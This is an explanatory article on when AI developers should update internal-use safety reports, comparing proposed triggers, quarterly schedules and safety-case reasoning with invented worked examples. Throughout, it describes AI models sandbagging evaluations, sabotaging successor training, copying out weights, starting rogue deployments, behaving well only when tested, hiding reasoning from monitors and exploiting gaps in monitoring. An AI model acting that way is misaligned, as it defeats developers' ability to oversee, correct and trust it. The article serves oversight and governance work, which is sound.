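# When a changed AI model or a new opportunity for misuse means an internal-use safety report must be updated

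## What is an internal-use report, and what is a safety case?

Internal use, or internal deployment, is a developer's use of an AI model for its own work. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models use them for their own coding, experiments and safety tests, often weeks or months before any customer can use them, and sometimes with no plan for a general release. An internal-use report describes the risks of that use, the company's safeguards and the risk that remains. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI all call for some version of this report.

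An internal-use report describes a company at one moment, but the company's models keep changing. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) propose that a developer renew the report whenever a change invalidates the report's safety case, the argument that the internal use is acceptably safe. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) discuss the same rule and add conditions in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

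### Why developers use models before releasing them

Part of the delay before a release is ordinary testing. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. For GPT-5, Delaney and colleagues can cite only the three weeks of access that the outside evaluator METR had, and they note that OpenAI's own testing may have started earlier. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7. At that point it gave access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners, because it judged the model too dangerous for general sale given its skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws.

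The other reason is that the models are useful. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has. A model that can do part of their work may therefore be worth more inside the company than on the market, and a company that hopes to build a lasting lead this way has a reason to keep the model from its competitors. In 2025 this was largely a forecast, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged that they had little public evidence. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic later disclosed a fourfold average productivity gain among staff who used Mythos Preview. This fits the forecast, although Anthropic was reporting on its own product.

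A model can be riskier inside the company than outside it, where customers use it through an interface with narrow permissions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal systems that may read proprietary code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. With such access, a misbehaving model could corrupt the training of its successors. Employees may also work with "helpful-only" variants, which comply with any request because they lack the usual training to refuse harmful ones.

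Internal models also get little outside scrutiny. When a model is on sale, users, researchers, journalists and competitors find faults in it and talk about them. Outsiders can't do this with an internal model, so they learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Studying the company's public models doesn't make up for this, because the internal ones are usually more capable.

For some years, the case for worrying about companies' internal use of AI models rested on inference. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot attempt to check it, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. METR examined the companies' most capable internal models and nonpublic information about how staff used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment",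 a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. The words "plausibly" and "minimal" both limit this finding, but it comes from people who had examined the models.

### What the report contains and who reads it

Delaney and colleagues organise the report around two threats. The first is autonomous misbehaviour, in which a model takes harmful action on its own initiative. It might underperform on a test to hide what it can do, interfere with the training of the next model, or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company. The second is the insider, an employee or contractor who misuses, steals or tampers with a model, perhaps on behalf of a foreign government. Either threat can lead to sabotage of the company's AI research, direct misuse such as a large cyberattack, or loss of the weights.

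This scheme excludes honest failures, such as faulty code on a task that was too hard for the model. It also excludes outside hackers who act without an insider's help, on the reasoning that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one.

On the first threat, the report should give the model's test results in AI research and software engineering, and the results of experiments that give it a chance to misbehave when it appears to be unwatched. It should list the tasks and permissions the company has given the model, any misbehaviour staff have observed, and how much model-written code goes into production without human review. On insiders, it should cover staff vetting, the number of people at each level of access, and how much more harm someone could do with the internal model than with a public one. Delaney and colleagues also want developers to set out the strongest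 counterarguments to their conclusion and to explain any evidence they leave out.

Charnock and colleagues sort their disclosures differently, under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. If a company will answer only a few questions, they would ask:

- which worrying behaviours it monitors, and what it plans to do on seeing one
- how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models
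- what safety mitigations it applies to internal models
- what share of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how

The two lists overlap a good deal, but Charnock and colleagues mainly list facts to disclose, while Delaney and colleagues want the facts arranged into an argument. This difference matters for updating because an argument may no longer support its conclusion after a single change, whereas the items in a list go out of date one at a time.

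The fullest version of the report goes to a regulator: the Office of Emergency Services in California, the Department of Financial Services in New York or the EU's AI Office. The public gets a summary, which the developer may redact to protect intellectual property or public safety. Material on insiders belongs in a separate confidential annex, because a description of vetting and monitoring would help insiders evade both. Delaney and colleagues add that a misbehaving model might also read whatever the company publishes. Charnock and colleagues would also give trusted outside evaluators access under confidentiality agreements.

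### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases spread through energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s made people doubt that following design rules was enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. It takes this definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives nearly the same definition.

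*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks the definition of a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. This means the developer makes a claim about safety, argues for it, supports the argument with evidence and states the assumptions under which the case holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the case persuades them otherwise.

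Take a company that lets an AI agent write code for its next model. A much simplified, invented safety case against one danger, hidden sabotage, might look like this:

| Part | Example for an internal coding agent |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | The agent is very unlikely to get sabotaged code into the next model's training system unnoticed. |
| Argument | The agent can only propose changes. A second AI model screens each one and an engineer approves it. Sabotage subtle enough to pass both checks is beyond the agent. |
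| Evidence | In trials, testers instructed the agent to slip harmful changes past both checks, and the checks caught nearly all of them. |
| Assumptions | The agent is the version that the testers tried. It cannot approve its own changes. Engineers review as carefully as they did in the trials. |

Suppose the company now lets the agent approve small changes itself. The trial results are still accurate, but they describe a process the company has abandoned, so the argument no longer supports the claim.

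Assumptions can also expire under set conditions. In the safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues, the claim is that the system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The sketch allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, plus a set amount of further training. Once the system exceeds those margins, the developer must prepare a new case.

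Delaney and colleagues ask for a less strict safety case than some industries do. It need not be a formal proof, and it must argue that the internal use does not add meaningfully to the risk that publicly available AI systems already pose. Buhl and colleagues report that critics say safety cases give false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on whether they work, though most practitioners think they do. AISI wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those available then. These problems also affect a rule that uses safety cases to decide when a report must be updated, because it is hard to tell whether a later change contradicts a vague case.

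### Means, motive and opportunity

Within the safety case, Delaney and colleagues separate three risk factors, a scheme they credit to forthcoming work by METR. Means is the ability to cause the harm, including covertly. Motive is the inclination to cause it. Opportunity is the chance to do so undetected, given the permissions, monitoring and other safeguards in place. The coding agent has the means if it can write sabotage that a reviewer would miss, and its opportunity depends on what it may change and who checks. A model has a motive if its training has left it disposed to act against its developer's intentions, whether or not it has feelings. For a human insider, the three terms have their everyday meanings, except that the model's help adds to the person's means.

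Harm requires all three, so in principle a developer could argue only that one of them is absent. But Delaney and colleagues advise arguing that all three are absent, so that the case still holds if new evidence undermines one of the arguments.

They expect arguments from missing means to weaken first, because models keep getting more capable. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) had earlier predicted much the same sequence in *Safety Cases*, under other names. Developers would begin with "inability" arguments (the system cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting), then move to "control" (it cannot do so under existing restrictions) and then to "trustworthiness" (it could, but reliably will not). Eventually they might have to defer to AI advisers about whether other AI systems are safe. Control corresponds roughly to opportunity, but it also depends on capability. Monitoring that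 contains a weak model may not contain a strong one, so a jump in capability can undermine the inability and control arguments at the same time.

Opportunity arguments are strongest when someone regularly tries to break them. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Those vulnerabilities existed before he found them, so a safety case that relied on those systems would have been weaker than it appeared, even though the model hadn't changed.

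Delaney and colleagues think motive will matter most in the long run, since capable models in wide use will have both the means and the opportunity. But motive is hard to measure, because models sometimes behave well under evaluation while holding other goals. METR's finding from early 2026 suggests that arguments from a lack of means or motive were already weakening. If internal agents plausibly had the ability and the motive for a small rogue deployment, a safety case against that danger had to rely mostly on their lack of opportunity.

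### Which models count as internally deployed

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper use almost the same words. Charnock and colleagues reject this definition. They count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks, meaning work that materially shapes the developer's AI research, development or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data, running evaluations or doing safety research. They argue that whether customers can also buy the model has little bearing on how much autonomy it has inside the company or how well it is monitored. They would call models that are only used internally "unreleased models" and study their special risks separately.

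Delaney and colleagues take a middle position, counting unreleased models as well as released models whose internal versions have enhanced capabilities, expanded access or weaker safety filters. Companies also set their own scope. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models, and covers internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that come from circumventing oversight.

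Suppose a developer releases a model in May and in June assigns the same model, unaltered, to review changes to its successor's training code. If internal deployment means exclusive availability, the June decision needs no report, because anyone can buy the model. Under the privileged-task definition the decision is reportable, and Charnock and colleagues would want it reported even if the developer thinks the existing safety case covers the risk. Delaney and colleagues would count it as internal use if the new job brings expanded access, which it probably does, but would apply a further test of risk before asking for a report. Conversely, an unreleased model that only drafts marketing copy meets the exclusive-availability definition but not the privileged-task one, though Charnock and colleagues expect such cases to be rare.

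The exclusive definition is easier to defend than this example suggests, because it refers to AI *systems*, and Stix and colleagues count prompts and connected databases as part of a system. On that reading, the May model plus its internal instructions and its link to the training code is a separate system that only the developer can use, so the June decision would count. But a company could just as easily choose the narrower reading. The privileged-task definition leaves less room for that choice, although it also covers a large share of a frontier developer's everyday work with AI. Charnock and colleagues concede that reportable changes could then be quite frequent, and that developers might rush their reports as a result.

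## How would the proposed trigger work?

To keep the number of reports manageable, Delaney and colleagues would have the developer answer three questions in order: whether the changed system is in scope, whether anything has invalidated the previous safety case, and whether three months have passed since the last report. The answers determine whether the developer must send its regulator a report and how thorough it should be. Charnock and colleagues start from the same idea but would have developers report more kinds of change.

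### Three questions for the developer

A system is in scope if it poses a higher risk than any AI system the developer has released. Delaney and colleagues name three ways this can come about:

- The system is more capable. It may be a next-generation model, or an existing model that further training has made a much better agent.
- It has fewer safety and oversight features, as a helpful-only model does.
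- The developer has trained it in a novel way that makes misalignment (a tendency to act against the developer's intentions) harder to rule out. An example is a model that reasons in numerical vectors, which staff can't read as they would read sentences.

A system that the developer has already assessed doesn't come into scope because of minor changes, such as a single new tool, a bug fix in an existing tool, or an edit to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each task). The developer may mention these changes in its next quarterly report. If a system is out of scope, the developer only has to do what the law already requires. California law may still impose requirements, because SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, regardless of their relative risk. Delaney and colleagues therefore recommend at least a brief report on any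 model above that threshold.

If a system is in scope, the developer next checks whether it has a safety case, and has to write one if it doesn't. If it already has one, the developer considers means, motive and opportunity. If the risk from any of these has risen since the previous report, the developer should submit a new report with an updated safety case. If the change has "significantly" invalidated the old case, the update should be comprehensive. If it has only partially invalidated the case, a targeted update on the factors that changed is enough. Both kinds of update are due within 14 days.

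A significant and unforeseen safety or security incident should also prompt a new safety case. "Unforeseen" presumably matters because a good safety case allows for some problems. If a developer has argued that its monitoring will catch an agent's occasional attempts to exceed its permissions, catching one is consistent with the case, but failing to notice one for a month is evidence against it. Delaney and colleagues don't specify how full the new case must be after an incident, and they treat it as separate from the incident reports required by law, which have their own deadlines.

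Finally, if three months have passed since the last report, the developer files a new one even if nothing has triggered an update. It can closely resemble the previous report if no new high-risk system has gone into use. This requirement is meant to catch small changes that add up to a large one, since internal models go through short-lived variants and experiments that may not look worth reporting individually. The interval matches the schedule in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although these laws also allow "another reasonable schedule".

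### Reporting new uses as well

Charnock and colleagues note that developers keep training, connecting and redeploying their internal systems, so there is probably no natural moment for a report. They propose that a developer report whenever its use of internal models changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. They leave the definition of "significant change" to future work, but suggest the safety-case test as one approach. Under that test, a report would be due if a model's capabilities, or its opportunity to subvert safety mechanisms, had changed in a way that undermined the published case.

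Under the proposed rule, a developer should also report any new privileged task, even one it thinks the existing safety case covers. The stated reason is that significant uses might otherwise go unrecorded. Another reason is that the developer could be wrong about what the safety case covers, and outsiders can't question its judgement if they never hear about the use.

Tying reports to changes in risk and to new uses also avoids having to decide at which stage of a model's development a report is due. The depth of each report depends on how much has changed, which limits the burden on developers. When nothing significant has happened, a developer still has to file something under the 90-day limit proposed by Charnock and colleagues, but it can be shorter. Their claim that the approach spares developers from filing new reports in such cases is therefore slightly overstated.

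Their main concession is that triggers can strain a company's staff and depend on the company to monitor itself. Their rule on new privileged uses adds to that strain and to the risk of rushed reports, because it calls for reports that the safety-case test would have filtered out. They set no deadline comparable to the 14 days and don't say whether a new use needs a full report or a short entry.

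### One quarter at an invented developer

Suppose a company files a full internal-use report on January 5. Its next full report is due on April 5, three months later (90 days, except in leap years). Between the two reports, the company makes four changes.

| Date | Change | Under Delaney and colleagues' rule | Under Charnock and colleagues' rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 19 | The coding agent gets a tool for searching internal documentation. | Note in the next quarterly report | Probably nothing before the next 90-day report |
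| February 2 | Staff start using a next-generation model. | Comprehensive update by February 16 | Report |
| March 2 | The new model starts generating training data, a use that the February update already covered. | Nothing before the next quarterly report | Report |
| March 9 | The new model may merge code without human review. | Targeted update by March 23 | Report |

The search tool is a minor change to a system the company has already assessed. The new model is more capable than anything the company has released, so it is in scope, and it clearly has greater means to cause harm. If the January safety case relied on the old agent being unable to write subtle sabotage, that argument may no longer hold at all. The company has to make the case again from the start.

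In March, only opportunity changes. The company's evidence on the model's abilities and inclinations is a few weeks old and still valid, so the company can refer back to it and focus on what the model could now add to the codebase unnoticed. A targeted update makes sense for this kind of change.

Even so, "partially" may be the wrong word. Suppose the February case relied mainly on human review. The company has now removed the safeguard its conclusion depended on, so it matters little that the other two factors are unchanged. A targeted update concentrates on "the changed factors", which could lead a developer to count the factors that changed instead of considering how important each one is. If the arguments from means and motive are already weak, as METR's finding suggests, losing human review could justify a comprehensive update.

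### Does a targeted update restart the quarterly clock?

Delaney and colleagues count the three months from "the last report" and don't specify whether a targeted update counts as one. In the example, the due date can shift by up to eleven weeks depending on which reports count. If only scheduled reports count, the quarterly report is due on April 5. If a comprehensive update counts too, the one filed on February 16 moves the due date to May 16. If the targeted update of March 23 also counts, the due date moves to June 23, and the company goes more than four months without reviewing the whole system. It could then file another narrow update in June and postpone the review again.

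A targeted update probably shouldn't restart the clock on the quarterly backstop, which exists to catch small changes. An update about permission to merge code, for example, would leave out small changes elsewhere. A comprehensive update should include them, so it seems reasonable to let it restart the clock and spare the company a near-duplicate report seven weeks later, though a developer on California's three-month schedule would have to make sure that the state agrees. The 90-day limit proposed by Charnock and colleagues is also unclear about whether an update restarts the clock. This could matter more under their proposal, because a report on a new privileged use might be only a few lines long.

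A developer is supposed to ask whether each risk factor has risen "since the previous report". If the March 23 update counts as the previous report, the company will next compare its model's capabilities with a document that didn't assess them. It would do better to compare each factor with the last report that examined it.

### Gaps in the wording

Delaney and colleagues describe when an update is required in two ways that don't quite match. A rise in the risk from any one factor calls for a new report, but the deadlines apply when a change has significantly or partly invalidated the safety case. Suppose some extra training makes the coding agent slightly better at programming, and earlier trials had shown that the company's checks catch sabotage even from much stronger models. The agent's means have increased slightly, but the safety case is about as convincing as before. The company would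 then owe a new report under the first wording, but nothing until the end of the quarter under the second.

Elsewhere, the guide calls for a report when a "substantially more capable or riskier" model goes into internal use, which supports the second reading. Charnock and colleagues also read the rule that way, since in their version the change has to undermine the safety case. This is probably the only workable reading for a company that adjusts its models every day. But it loses the main advantage of the stricter reading, under which a developer only has to notice that a risk has increased and doesn't have to decide whether its own safety argument still holds.

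A more serious gap in the scope test is that its three conditions cover capability, safeguards and training methods but not wider permissions. The omission is odd, because Delaney and colleagues include "expanded access" in their definition of internal use and again when they explain what makes internal use riskier than public release. It may be a slip, but a developer who followed the list literally could stop before reaching the question about opportunity.

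Suppose the invented company had released its new model to customers on March 5. When it lets the model merge code four days later, the model is no longer more capable than the company's public products. The company could still count the loss of human review as fewer oversight features, so this change probably stays in scope. If the company had instead given the released model write access to stored training data and left the monitoring unchanged, the change would meet none of the three conditions, even though it could be an even better opportunity for a model inclined to sabotage its successor. It would be in scope only if the developer applied the general test, a higher risk than any released system, and ignored the list of conditions.

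The exemption for minor changes makes such cases easier to miss. A single new tool that searches documentation is harmless, but one that launches training runs may not be. Kwon and Casper note that the EU's Code of Practice gives "access to additional tools" as an example of a change that can require an updated report. Adding permissions to the scope list, and judging a tool by what it lets the model do, would fix most of this problem. The rule on new privileged uses would not cover a model that does its old job with wider permissions, because there is no new use to report. The developer would have to recognise the wider permissions as a significant change.

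### Reporting after the change

Even when the trigger works as intended, the report comes after the change. The invented company starts using its new model on February 2 and has until February 16 to explain why this is safe. In the meantime, the latest document its regulator holds describes a weaker model. The company doesn't need the regulator's approval, so the update in effect tells the regulator what the company has already decided and why.

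The company may already have tested the model before using it internally. Charnock and colleagues mention that Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test the alignment of Mythos Preview before its wide internal deployment. Delaney and colleagues expect a report on a major capability jump to cover testers' attempts to break the safeguards and studies of how much the model would help someone do harm. A developer that began this work only when its staff started using the model would struggle to finish within the 14-day deadline, so the deadline may encourage earlier testing.

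Requiring approval in advance would also be difficult because there may be no obvious point at which to ask for it. Kwon and Casper observe that a model can move gradually from experimental use to operational reliance, without any moment that clearly counts as deployment. This affects the 14 days as well, because Delaney and colleagues don't define the event that starts the count. In the example, everyone starts using the model on February 2. At a real company, a few researchers might try an early version in January, and most engineers might depend on it by March. The developer could defend almost any date in between. Counting from the day the developer noticed that the safety case had failed would be worse, because it would reward developers for not checking.

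### Triggers or fixed dates?

Fixed reporting dates work badly when a large change comes just after a report. A company that filed on January 5 and started using a much stronger model on January 6 could wait three months before reporting the change. Kwon and Casper warn that quarterly reports on systems like these may amount to "periodic snapshots of moving targets". Charnock and colleagues point out that if reports are instead tied to public releases, like the system cards developers publish alongside new models, internal uses unconnected with the released model may go unreported.

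The other complaint about fixed dates is that they waste effort. Microsoft made it in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a two-page submission on a draft of the Code of Practice. Under the draft, developers would have reported every six months on whether they were following their safety frameworks and whether the frameworks were adequate. Microsoft called this "not risk-based" and predicted that it would divert safety engineers and researchers into producing redundant documents. It asked for updates to model reports only "as deemed necessary based on major shifts in a model's risk profile". The German Bundestag's lobby register shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the submission to the federal economy ministry on February 10, 2025 (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*,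 2025).

Microsoft's concern about redundancy is valid, and letting developers mostly reaffirm an unchanged safety case is a reasonable response. Charnock and colleagues also expect most of the cost of reporting to come at the start, when a developer must inventory its internal models, but they give no figures. Microsoft's alternative has a bigger problem, because the company itself would decide whether a "major shift" had occurred. A major shift is also a much higher bar than a rise in any one risk factor, and a new permission for an existing model might never meet it.

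In April 2025, Microsoft responded to the next draft in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*. It didn't repeat the objection to six-monthly reports, but it opposed having to submit risk information on a new model four weeks after first notifying the regulator. It argued that in most cases the model would still be in training, so the assessment would be premature and misleading. It also wanted to drop the requirements to track and report near misses, a category it considered too vague. Dropping them would weaken any trigger that relies on incidents, since a near miss can show that a safeguard is failing before anyone gets hurt. Microsoft later signed the final Code, according to MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models*.

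Charnock and colleagues say fixed reporting dates are probably simpler to enforce and easier to verify. A regulator can see when a quarterly report is missing. If developers report only after a trigger, the regulator can't tell whether a company that files nothing has had no changes or has decided not to report them.

A case at Google shows how much can depend on the company's own view of a change. Google's safety framework commits it to new evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it upgraded its reasoning system, Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a spokesperson first said Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and the existing evaluations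 applied. Google later added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Model Republic that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. Google may have done all the testing it promised, but journalists could raise the question only because Deep Think was a public product with a published score, and they would have had no reason to ask about an internal model.

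Combining triggers with dates doesn't fully remove this dependence on the developer. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February, with more training, new tools and new workflows. By March the system may be substantially different, yet the company has reported nothing because it judged each change immaterial. When the quarterly report is due, the regulator receives a summary under the California and New York laws, not the underlying test data. Delaney and colleagues partly address this problem by proposing that the current system be compared with the one in the last report, which would capture the cumulative effect of small changes. But if no single change prompts that comparison, it may not happen until the next quarterly report.

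At least one developer already combines the two approaches for its testing. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how AI developers change their safety frameworks, quotes a company that aims to evaluate its systems for loss-of-control risks every quarter, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Outsiders could check a figure like this more easily than a phrase like "significant change", if the company says how it measures performance.

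## When does a change invalidate a safety case?

A safety case can fail in several ways, and the rule Delaney and colleagues propose doesn't clearly cover all of them. In the earlier hypothetical example, the coding agent's developer claims that sabotage is very unlikely to get past two checks, a screening model and an engineer.

| Situation | Example | Does the proposed rule require an update? |
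| --- | --- | --- |
| The conclusion is now false. | The agent has become good enough to get sabotage past both checks. | Yes, if the developer finds out |
| The conclusion may be true, but the argument no longer supports it. | The developer drops the engineer's review. The screening model might still be enough. | Yes |
| The evidence concerns an older system. | The developer installs a new version of the agent and hasn't repeated the trials. | Unclear |
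| The risk has risen but stays within the accepted margin. | The agent can now propose changes to more of the codebase, behind the same checks. | Depends on which wording applies |

A developer will rarely learn directly that its safety case's conclusion is false, because successful sabotage goes unnoticed. The developer usually finds out, if at all, by discovering that part of its argument no longer holds. A rule that covered only false conclusions would mostly apply after accidents.

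A safety argument can fail while the system remains safe. If a developer's argument relied on two checks and only one remains, the developer may be able to write a new argument for the same conclusion. The update requirement exists to make it do so, since staff would otherwise have little reason to. A system can perform better, with no visible harm, even though parts of its safety argument have become invalid, as Denney and Pai (2024) point out in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, an aviation paper from NASA's Ames Research Center.

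Old evidence is the hardest of the four to classify. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that retraining, fine-tuning and wider tool access "invalidate static evidence". This is slightly too strong, because tests of last month's version still provide some information about this month's. Delaney and colleagues let developers reuse recent results that "remain valid", but they don't explain how to tell which results do. Their trigger for an update is an increase in risk, but after a version change, perhaps nobody knows whether the risk has increased. A developer could then treat "no known increase" as "no increase" and carry on without an update.

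The invented safety case avoids this problem because it lists as an assumption that the agent is the version the testers tried. Once the developer installs a new version, that assumption is false and the argument no longer holds, however the new version behaves. Without the assumption, the developer could dispute whether the new version had invalidated the safety case.

If risk rises but stays within the accepted margin, the developer's conclusion is still true. Only the stricter of the two wordings described in the previous section requires an update in that case.

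### A worked example with probabilities

Suppose the developer puts a number on each risk factor for the coming year. It thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent has the means to write sabotage subtle enough to matter. If the agent does have the means, there is a 10% chance that it also has a motive. If it has both, there is a 20% chance that it gets an opportunity to act undetected. Harm requires all three, so the developer multiplies them:

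0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001

The result is one in a thousand, and the developer has said it will accept up to two in a thousand. All these figures are invented.

| What happens | Means | Motive | Opportunity | Risk | Limit of 0.002 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original case | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.001 | Met |
| The agent gets wider permissions. | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0015 | Met |
| A far more capable model replaces the agent. | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | Exceeded |

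Wider permissions raise the risk by half, but it is still under the limit and the safety case remains valid, whereas the far more capable model raises the risk to five times the limit and invalidates the case. The stricter wording of the rule requires an update for both changes. This has some merit, because a regulator told about the wider permissions learns that the developer has used up half of its remaining margin.

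If the other two factors stay the same, any one factor can double before the risk passes the limit. Two smaller increases can also push the risk past the limit. Suppose opportunity rises from 0.2 to 0.3 in March, and new training raises motive from 0.1 to 0.15 in April. Either change alone would give a risk of 0.0015, but together they give 0.00225, which is over the limit. A developer that checked each change separately against the original case would approve both.

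### Why the factors don't change separately

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the developer estimates each one assuming the earlier conditions are met. The 0.2 for opportunity is the chance that a model *with the means and the motive* gets past the checks. The developer based this number on trials with the old agent, so it has to make a new estimate for a better agent.

Suppose a modest upgrade raises means from 0.05 to 0.08. If the developer changes only that number, the risk comes to 0.0016 and the case seems to hold. But an agent that programs better also writes sabotage that is harder to spot, so the same screening model and engineers will catch less of it. If opportunity is really 0.35 for the new agent, the risk is 0.0028 and the case has failed, even though no permissions have changed. Delaney and colleagues write that opportunity arguments become much harder to maintain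 once models exceed human ability in software engineering and cybersecurity, because such models may find weaknesses in the systems meant to contain them.

The estimate of motive can shift in the same way. Suppose that before any testing, the developer thought there was a one in four chance that the agent had a motive for sabotage. It then ran tests that would expose two thirds of the models that have one, and the agent passed. If models without a motive always pass, the chance falls to 0.1:

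(1/4 × 1/3) ÷ (1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4) = 0.1

A more capable model is more likely to recognise a test and behave well because of it. If the same tests would expose only one third of the models with a motive, a pass lowers the chance that the model has a motive only to about 0.18. The test result is weaker evidence, even if the agent's inclinations are no worse than before, because a badly disposed model could now have passed too. With means at 0.08, motive at 0.18 and opportunity at 0.35, the risk is about 0.005, or two and a half times the limit, although the upgrade had appeared to fit comfortably within the developer's margin.

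No developer can estimate these quantities precisely. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, considered whether each piece of evidence was more likely if the safety claim was true than if it was false. They chose not to publish numbers because the inputs were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. A developer can still use the structure of the calculation without trusting the figures. After an upgrade, it should re-examine its evidence on all three factors, even if the upgrade was meant to affect only one.

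### Which changes affect which factor?

The table below sorts some common changes by the factor they affect most directly. The last column lists discoveries, in which the developer learns something new about an unchanged system.

| Factor | Changes to the system | Discoveries about an unchanged system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Means | Further training; new tools; more computing power while the model works; training that makes its reasoning harder to read | Better testing brings out abilities that earlier tests missed; the model turns out to have underperformed deliberately |
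| Motive | New training data or rewards; long autonomous tasks unlike anything in the tests | Staff catch the model tampering with tests; another developer's model misbehaves badly |
| Opportunity | Wider permissions; less human review; new uses; more agents at once; a different monitoring model | A tester finds a gap in the monitoring; someone gets past controls that looked adequate on paper |

Some of these changes don't alter the trained model. Charnock and colleagues note that using more computing power when a model runs can raise its effective capabilities far beyond what the scale of its training suggests. Barrett and colleagues make a similar point about situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances. A model may have little of it in a short test and much more once it has memory, web access and company documents. Barrett and colleagues describe an internal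 AI system as eleven components, including the tools, the monitors and the people who review its work. The evaluations behind the safety case they reviewed had tested only one of these components, the language model.

Training that makes a model's reasoning harder to read affects all three factors. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors check it for signs of trouble. If a developer trains a model on what this reasoning contains, the model may learn to leave out those signs while behaving as before. Delaney and colleagues list this problem under means, because it concerns the ability to act covertly. It also increases opportunity, since a monitor that relies on the written reasoning will miss more, and it weakens any evidence about motive drawn from that reasoning. Delaney and colleagues cite at least two incidents in which Anthropic trained models this way by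 accident.

Running more agents can weaken human review even if each agent's permissions stay the same. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI systems can produce more output than people can realistically check, and that reviewers suffer from alert fatigue and come to trust automated work too much. An engineer who has approved several hundred good changes from the coding agent may start to skim. The safety case assumed that engineers would review as carefully as they did in the trials, so it may no longer hold even though the company has made no change that it could report.

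The proposed rule is poorly worded for cases where a developer discovers an existing risk. Suppose a tester finds in April a gap that has been in the screening since January. The developer's estimate of the risk goes up, but the risk itself hasn't changed. Read literally, a rule about risk that "has increased since the previous report" wouldn't apply. The separate provision for unforeseen incidents might not apply either, since nobody has exploited the gap. This omission is probably unintended, because Delaney and colleagues want reports to include test results on safeguards and even misbehaviour by other companies' models, neither of which involves a change to the developer's own system. A clearer test would be whether the developer's best estimate of the risk has risen, for whatever reason.

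A newly discovered problem doesn't always invalidate a safety case. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an AISI article by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, gives the example of a team that learns from social media of a new jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions). The team can check whether the safety case already accounts for jailbreaks. The argument still holds if the developer assumed that users would find some and relied on another safeguard to limit the damage, but it fails if the developer argued that the model would always refuse.

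### Building tripwires into a safety case

A developer can decide in advance what would count against its case. Barrett and colleagues recommend three things for this purpose:

- triggers for a new assessment, such as a model update or a jump in test results
- a process for collecting anomalies and near misses from everyday use
- explicit limits on the case's validity, in terms of the model version, the setting and the level of capability

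Without these, they write, even a well-made case "degrades silently" as the system changes.

The simplest sign that a safety case needs updating is that one of its stated assumptions is no longer true. Some assumptions are easy to check. For "The agent cannot approve its own changes", the developer could have software check the permission settings every night. "Engineers review as carefully as they did in the trials" is just as important but harder to check, because no setting records how carefully someone reads.

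Defeaters help with assumptions of this second kind. A defeater is a possibility that, if true, would undermine a claim in the safety case. For the claim that engineers catch sabotage, one defeater is that they approve changes without reading them. Another is that the agent recognised that the trials were tests and held back. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) summarises a method that safety engineers Hawkins and Ryan Conmy developed for using defeaters. The analyst challenges the safety case systematically and works out what evidence would support each challenge. Monitors then look for that evidence while the system runs, with a trigger for each possible violation. The 2026 paper also uses the incoming evidence to raise or lower confidence in a claim. This suits AI systems better than a verdict of valid or invalid, because a few hasty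 approvals should make the developer somewhat less confident in its engineers without invalidating the whole case.

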